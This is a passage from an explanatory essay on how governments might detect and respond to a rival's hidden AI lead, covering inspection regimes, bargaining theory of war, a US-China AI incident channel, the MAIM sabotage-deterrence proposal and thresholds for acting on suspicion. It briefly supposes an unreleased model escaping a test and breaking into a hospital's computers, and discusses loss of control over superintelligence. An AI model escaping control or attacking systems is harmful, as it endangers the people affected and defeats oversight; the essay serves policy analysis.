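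The Biopreparat case is a reason for caution about relying on leaks to expose secret programmes. Earlier calculations assumed that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given month. Suppose only 3,000 of Biopreparat's staff knew its real purpose. Over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, they worked a combined 540,000 months, and only he gave a full account. That is about one leak per 540,000 employee-months, a rate more than fifty times lower than assumed. The figure is rough because Western agencies had picked up fragments from others. Even so, a closed state can evidently keep a very large programme secret for a long time.

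As with biological facilities, it is hard to tell what an AI facility is being used for. The same data centre can run a medical or a military model, just as the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. The Western experts who toured Biopreparat had an advantage because a defector had told them what to look for.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Inspectors have had more success with nuclear material. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare their uranium and plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures these materials and monitors the sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. In the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha while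 Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb project elsewhere on the same site.

Governments responded in the 1990s with stronger agreements that made it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Intelligence agencies can also tip off inspectors. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system.

For AI, this suggests that checking declared data centres will not be enough and inspectors will need tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker also found that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Governments might therefore start with a modest AI agreement, even one with gaps, so that they have inspectors and legal powers to build on after a scare.

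Some of the IAEA's methods have no equivalent in AI. Its inspectors can wipe dust from a wall and find particles of enriched uranium years after the enrichment took place. A calculation leaves no such trace in a data centre unless somebody records it.

This also limits the usefulness of surprise visits like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in a country before they can enter the suspected site. Chemical traces may still be present in a factory after four and a half days, but someone could erase a computer file in seconds. Under an AI agreement, inspectors would need to have the codes from the Oxford proposal, or similar records, before any visit.

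No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though international investigators blamed Syria's forces for chemical attacks. An AI agreement could let each side make a fixed number of inspections a year without giving a reason, so that no country would have to make a formal accusation. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles did this, at first allowing each side 20 short-notice inspections a year.

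Such visits work best alongside other information. If a country has 200 declared data centres and inspectors choose 20 at random each year, any given centre has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of avoiding a visit for five years. Inspectors choosing from the declared list would never select an undeclared facility.

The missile inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban on the missiles continued. Harris and Harris date Russia's systematic violations to the mid-2000s.

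## Deciding how to respond to a suspected hidden lead

The United States privately told Russia in 2013 that it suspected Russia of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the breach throughout. Until late 2017, American officials would not publicly name the missile they objected to, partly because the name might have helped Russia work out how they knew about it.

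Anyone who suspects a hidden AI lead usually has to decide how to respond without conclusive evidence. If the project is real, doing nothing lets it continue. Acting on a mistaken suspicion can harm an innocent company, expose the accuser's sources or, between governments, start a conflict over a project that doesn't exist.

### How a secret can lead to a war nobody wants

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tries to explain why states fight even though war is costly and they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20. War is then worth an average of $30 to each state ($50 − $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

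Now suppose one of them secretly builds an AI system that raises its chance of winning to 95 per cent. War is worth $75 to that state, so it will accept no less. Its rival doesn't know about the system, so it still expects an even chance and wants at least $30. Together they want at least $105, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. If the rival had known about the system, it would have expected to lose and accepted almost any offer.

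A rival learns nothing from a state's claim to have an advanced AI system, because a state without one would also gain by making that claim. Actions that a weaker state would not risk are more convincing, but some, such as mobilising troops, can make war more likely.

Fearon's example of hidden strength is Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved and had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses. But the Russians would not have believed a boast, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. In July 1914, by contrast, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and German leaders wrongly dismissed this as bluster.

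Fearon also thinks wars can start because states cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, describes this as the greater danger with AI. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier promise, and nobody could punish it, so its rivals might attack before it gained that advantage.

A first-strike advantage makes this worse. If the attacker in the $100 example has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each state can expect $55 from attacking first, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case. A stock of secret software flaws comes closer to it than most weapons do, because an attacker can exploit the flaws only while the target is unaware of them.

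Erik Gartzke replied in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States nearly always have military secrets and seldom fight over them. Gartzke compared explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads. So a hidden lead can make war more likely, but nobody can predict war from the secret alone.

### When to reveal a capability

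A hidden capability cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but revealing it may destroy its value. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it has others that could do the same job and if its adversary can do little in response. Late in the Cold War, for example, the United States let the Soviet Union see that it could hunt Soviet missile submarines, but hid its methods for disrupting Soviet nuclear command.

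A spy agency that knows of only one flaw in a rival's air-defence software should keep quiet, because the rival would patch the flaw if it found out. If the agency has an AI that will find fifty more flaws next month, it can reveal one to prove its strength and still have others to use. A demonstration therefore suggests that the agency has more in reserve. Silence is harder to interpret, since the agency might have nothing or might have something it cannot replace.

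Publishing a formally verified proof can demonstrate an AI's ability while giving away little, because the proof need not reveal how the AI works. But a rival would still have to guess whether the same AI can design weapons, and whether the country that published the proof built the AI or borrowed it.

A government that has fallen behind in AI also has reason to bluff by hinting at a secret system. Saddam Hussein described a similar motive after his capture, when he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. American analysts saw his refusal to admit them as a sign of guilt.

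An assessor can test a government's hints that it has a hidden AI system by setting a new problem with a short deadline. A government that is bluffing will probably fail. One that has the system may decline the test because it would rather keep the system hidden, so only a success is informative.

### From a private question to sabotage

| Response | Evidence it needs | What it reveals about the accuser's sources | If the suspicion is wrong |
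|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | One credible sign | Very little, if the questions are broad | Some embarrassment |
| Request for access | Independent signs that point to a particular site or model | Which site or model the accuser knows about | An innocent party exposes its secrets, or refuses and looks guilty |
| Public accusation | Evidence that outsiders can check | Whatever the accuser publishes to persuade them | The accuser loses credibility, and the accused may be unable to prove its innocence |
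| Restrictions on supply | Strong evidence, unless the rules cover a whole country | Which suppliers and routes the accuser watches | Ordinary businesses suffer, and the target may retaliate |
| Matching effort | Good reason to think the lead is real and important | Little, though a large effort is hard to hide | The accuser may start the race it feared |
| Sabotage | Near certainty about the target and its purpose | How the attacker got in, and perhaps who helped | The accuser has attacked an innocent party |

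A private conversation can be informative even if the other side lies. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured President Kennedy that Soviet help to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy already had photographs of Soviet missiles there but did not mention them. He learned that the Soviet government was willing to mislead him, and gave away nothing about American spying. A regulator can similarly ask a company to list its models without revealing which ones it already knows about. Such a question might prompt a guilty company to destroy evidence, so the regulator should first order it to preserve its records.

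A request for access can resolve a suspicion in return for an acceptable concession. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After the United States promised food aid, North Korea let an American team visit the site in May 1999, and the team found empty tunnels. A tour of an AI data centre would be less conclusive, so the request should also cover records and interviews.

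A week after Gromyko's visit, the American ambassador showed the photographs of the missiles to the United Nations. They convinced people who had no reason to trust the United States, but they also showed the Soviet Union how much American aircraft could photograph. Evidence about a hidden AI will seldom be so easy to understand. People will probably disbelieve a public accusation that depends on unnamed sources, especially after the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

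The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips without waiting for evidence of a particular secret project. On 16 November 2026 it issued new rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Because such rules apply broadly, they don't reveal an intelligence source, but they also affect people who have done nothing suspicious. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. China could also let a ban on selling gallium and other critical minerals to the United States resume.

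Restrictions can also make a country harder to monitor. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, while it develops its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). American officials can demand records of Nvidia's sales, but not of a Chinese manufacturer's sales to a Chinese ministry.

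The United States pursued the Manhattan Project partly because it feared that Germany was ahead. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were far from building a bomb. The United States carried on, and by then the Soviet Union had its own project. Acting on a mistaken suspicion is less risky when the response is defensive. If a government repairs its software because it fears a rival has a secret flaw-finding AI, the repairs are useful even if the AI does not exist.

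Mistaken sabotage is much harder to undo. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, largely because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made medicines, and the United States never produced convincing proof that it made anything else. Hitting the right target can also backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret weapons programme. Cyberattacks can expose the attacker's methods. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread to other computers, and by 2010 security researchers were studying it.

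### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A government that can quickly ask its rival about a strange event is less likely to fight over a misunderstanding. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held a first AI dialogue shortly before their September 2026 summit. At the summit they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "SI", for President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

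InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would share. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

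In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and probably assign technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. Victims may struggle to tell these apart. If an unreleased Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, a prompt warning from Beijing could keep the United States from retaliating.

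But the warning would also reveal that the model existed and what it could do, so a government with a hidden lead has a strong reason not to send it. The government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The channel therefore seems more useful for preventing misunderstandings about systems that both sides already know about than for uncovering secret ones.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no further details. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans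 in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a harsher way to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

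1. A state that races to build superintelligence will either control the result or lose control of it.
2. If it keeps control, it could dominate every other state. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. Both outcomes threaten its rivals' survival, so they have good reason to stop the project.
4. They can do so, because AI projects are easy to damage. Hackers could quietly spoil a training run or cut off the power, and missiles could destroy the data centre.
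5. Each state knows this and is therefore reluctant to make the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position. They want states to stabilise it by clarifying how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities. Their main concern is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with almost no human involvement and might make a decade's progress in a year.

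Critics doubt that states could see such a project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a software breakthrough, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect visibility. Their reply is plausible for the largest American companies, if Chinese spies have penetrated them as thoroughly as Harris and Harris believe, but much less plausible for a small, loyal team inside a closed state.

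MAIM could also encourage secrecy. If a state expects its rivals to attack any large project they can see, it has a reason to hide the next one, as Iraq did after Osirak.

Thresholds are another weakness because AI takes over research gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear explosion. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that waiting for intelligence recursion could leave too little time to respond, and calls for earlier and clearer limits. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can live with vague limits, as they do in nuclear policy, and clarify them over time. But METR and Anthropic disagreed about such a threshold even though both had inside information, and a hostile government would have much less.

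In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether sabotage would be effective. An attack might only delay a project, because its owner can repair the damage and still has the researchers and their methods. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so a state that is unsure can wait. MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on a forecast, and the victim may strike back.

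Hendrycks and Khoja argue more broadly that the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race would also be dangerous and states may not be able to verify a treaty. That is a serious argument if a rival really is about to gain control over everyone else, but it does not justify attacking a project for being two or three months ahead.

### How sure to be before acting

An assessor who has chosen a possible response still needs to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Let *p* be the probability that the hidden project exists, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real project. If acting would prevent the whole loss, it costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, while doing nothing costs *p* × *M*. Acting is better when:

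*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a hidden lead is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The regulator investigating a company's missing metallurgists and unexplained furnaces put the probability of a hidden lead at 23 per cent if the two reports were independent and 9 per cent if they came from one unreliable witness. It should act only if the reports are independent.

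The answer is sensitive to both costs, which are in millions of dollars in this table.

| False alarm | Miss | Threshold | At 9 per cent | At 23 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | Wait | Act |
| 5 | 90 | 5% | Act | Act |
| 30 | 90 | 25% | Wait | Wait |
| 10 | 190 | 5% | Act | Act |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | Wait | Wait |

The harms of a miss and a false alarm affect the decision only through their ratio. The two suspicions lead to different decisions when a miss is between about 3.3 and 10.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Outside that range, the decision is the same whether or not the witnesses were independent.

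When the cost of a miss is uncertain, the assessor should average the possible costs before calculating the threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 million, and a miss is equally likely to cost $20 million or $340 million. The average miss costs $180 million, so the threshold is about 5 per cent. Calculating a threshold for each possible cost and averaging the two would give 18 per cent, and the regulator would wrongly ignore the 9 per cent suspicion.

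This also makes the rule easy to abuse, because someone who imagines a terrible enough miss can justify acting on almost any suspicion. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the American vice-president Dick Cheney said in 2001 that even a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Under the formula, acting on a 1 per cent chance means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The assessor should be just as imaginative about what could go wrong after a false alarm.

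Few responses would prevent the whole loss, so *M* should be the loss the action would prevent, minus any harm the action does even when the suspicion is right. If demanding the company's records would prevent only $30 million of the $90 million loss, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and even the stronger suspicion is below it.

Each response has its own threshold. If a private letter would cost $1 million in a false alarm and prevent $20 million of losses from a real project, its threshold is just under 5 per cent. The regulator could then send a letter at 9 per cent suspicion and demand records at 23 per cent, assuming the demand would prevent the whole loss. If the company's reply is evasive, and such a reply is three times as likely from a guilty company as from an innocent one, the suspicion would rise from 9 to 23 per cent, enough to justify demanding records. A convincing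 reply would lower the suspicion, and the regulator could stop there.

The same method shows why sabotage is so hard to justify. Suppose a rival's dominance and a war would each do 100 units of harm, and an attack on the rival's data centre has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, whether or not the suspicion is right. Attacking on a false alarm then does 10 units of harm on average. Suppose also that a real project would certainly bring dominance and that the attack has an even chance of stopping it. Attacking a real project then prevents 50 units of harm on average and adds 10 from the risk of war, for a net benefit of 40. The attack is therefore justified only if the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20 per cent.

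On those figures, a 23 per cent chance that the project exists would justify the attack. If the chance of war is 20 per cent instead of 10, the probability needed to justify an attack doubles to 40 per cent. If the chance of war stays at 10 per cent but the project has only a 20 per cent chance of bringing dominance, an attack prevents an expected loss of 10 and adds an expected loss of 10 from war. Sabotage would then have no net benefit even if the attacker were certain that the project existed.
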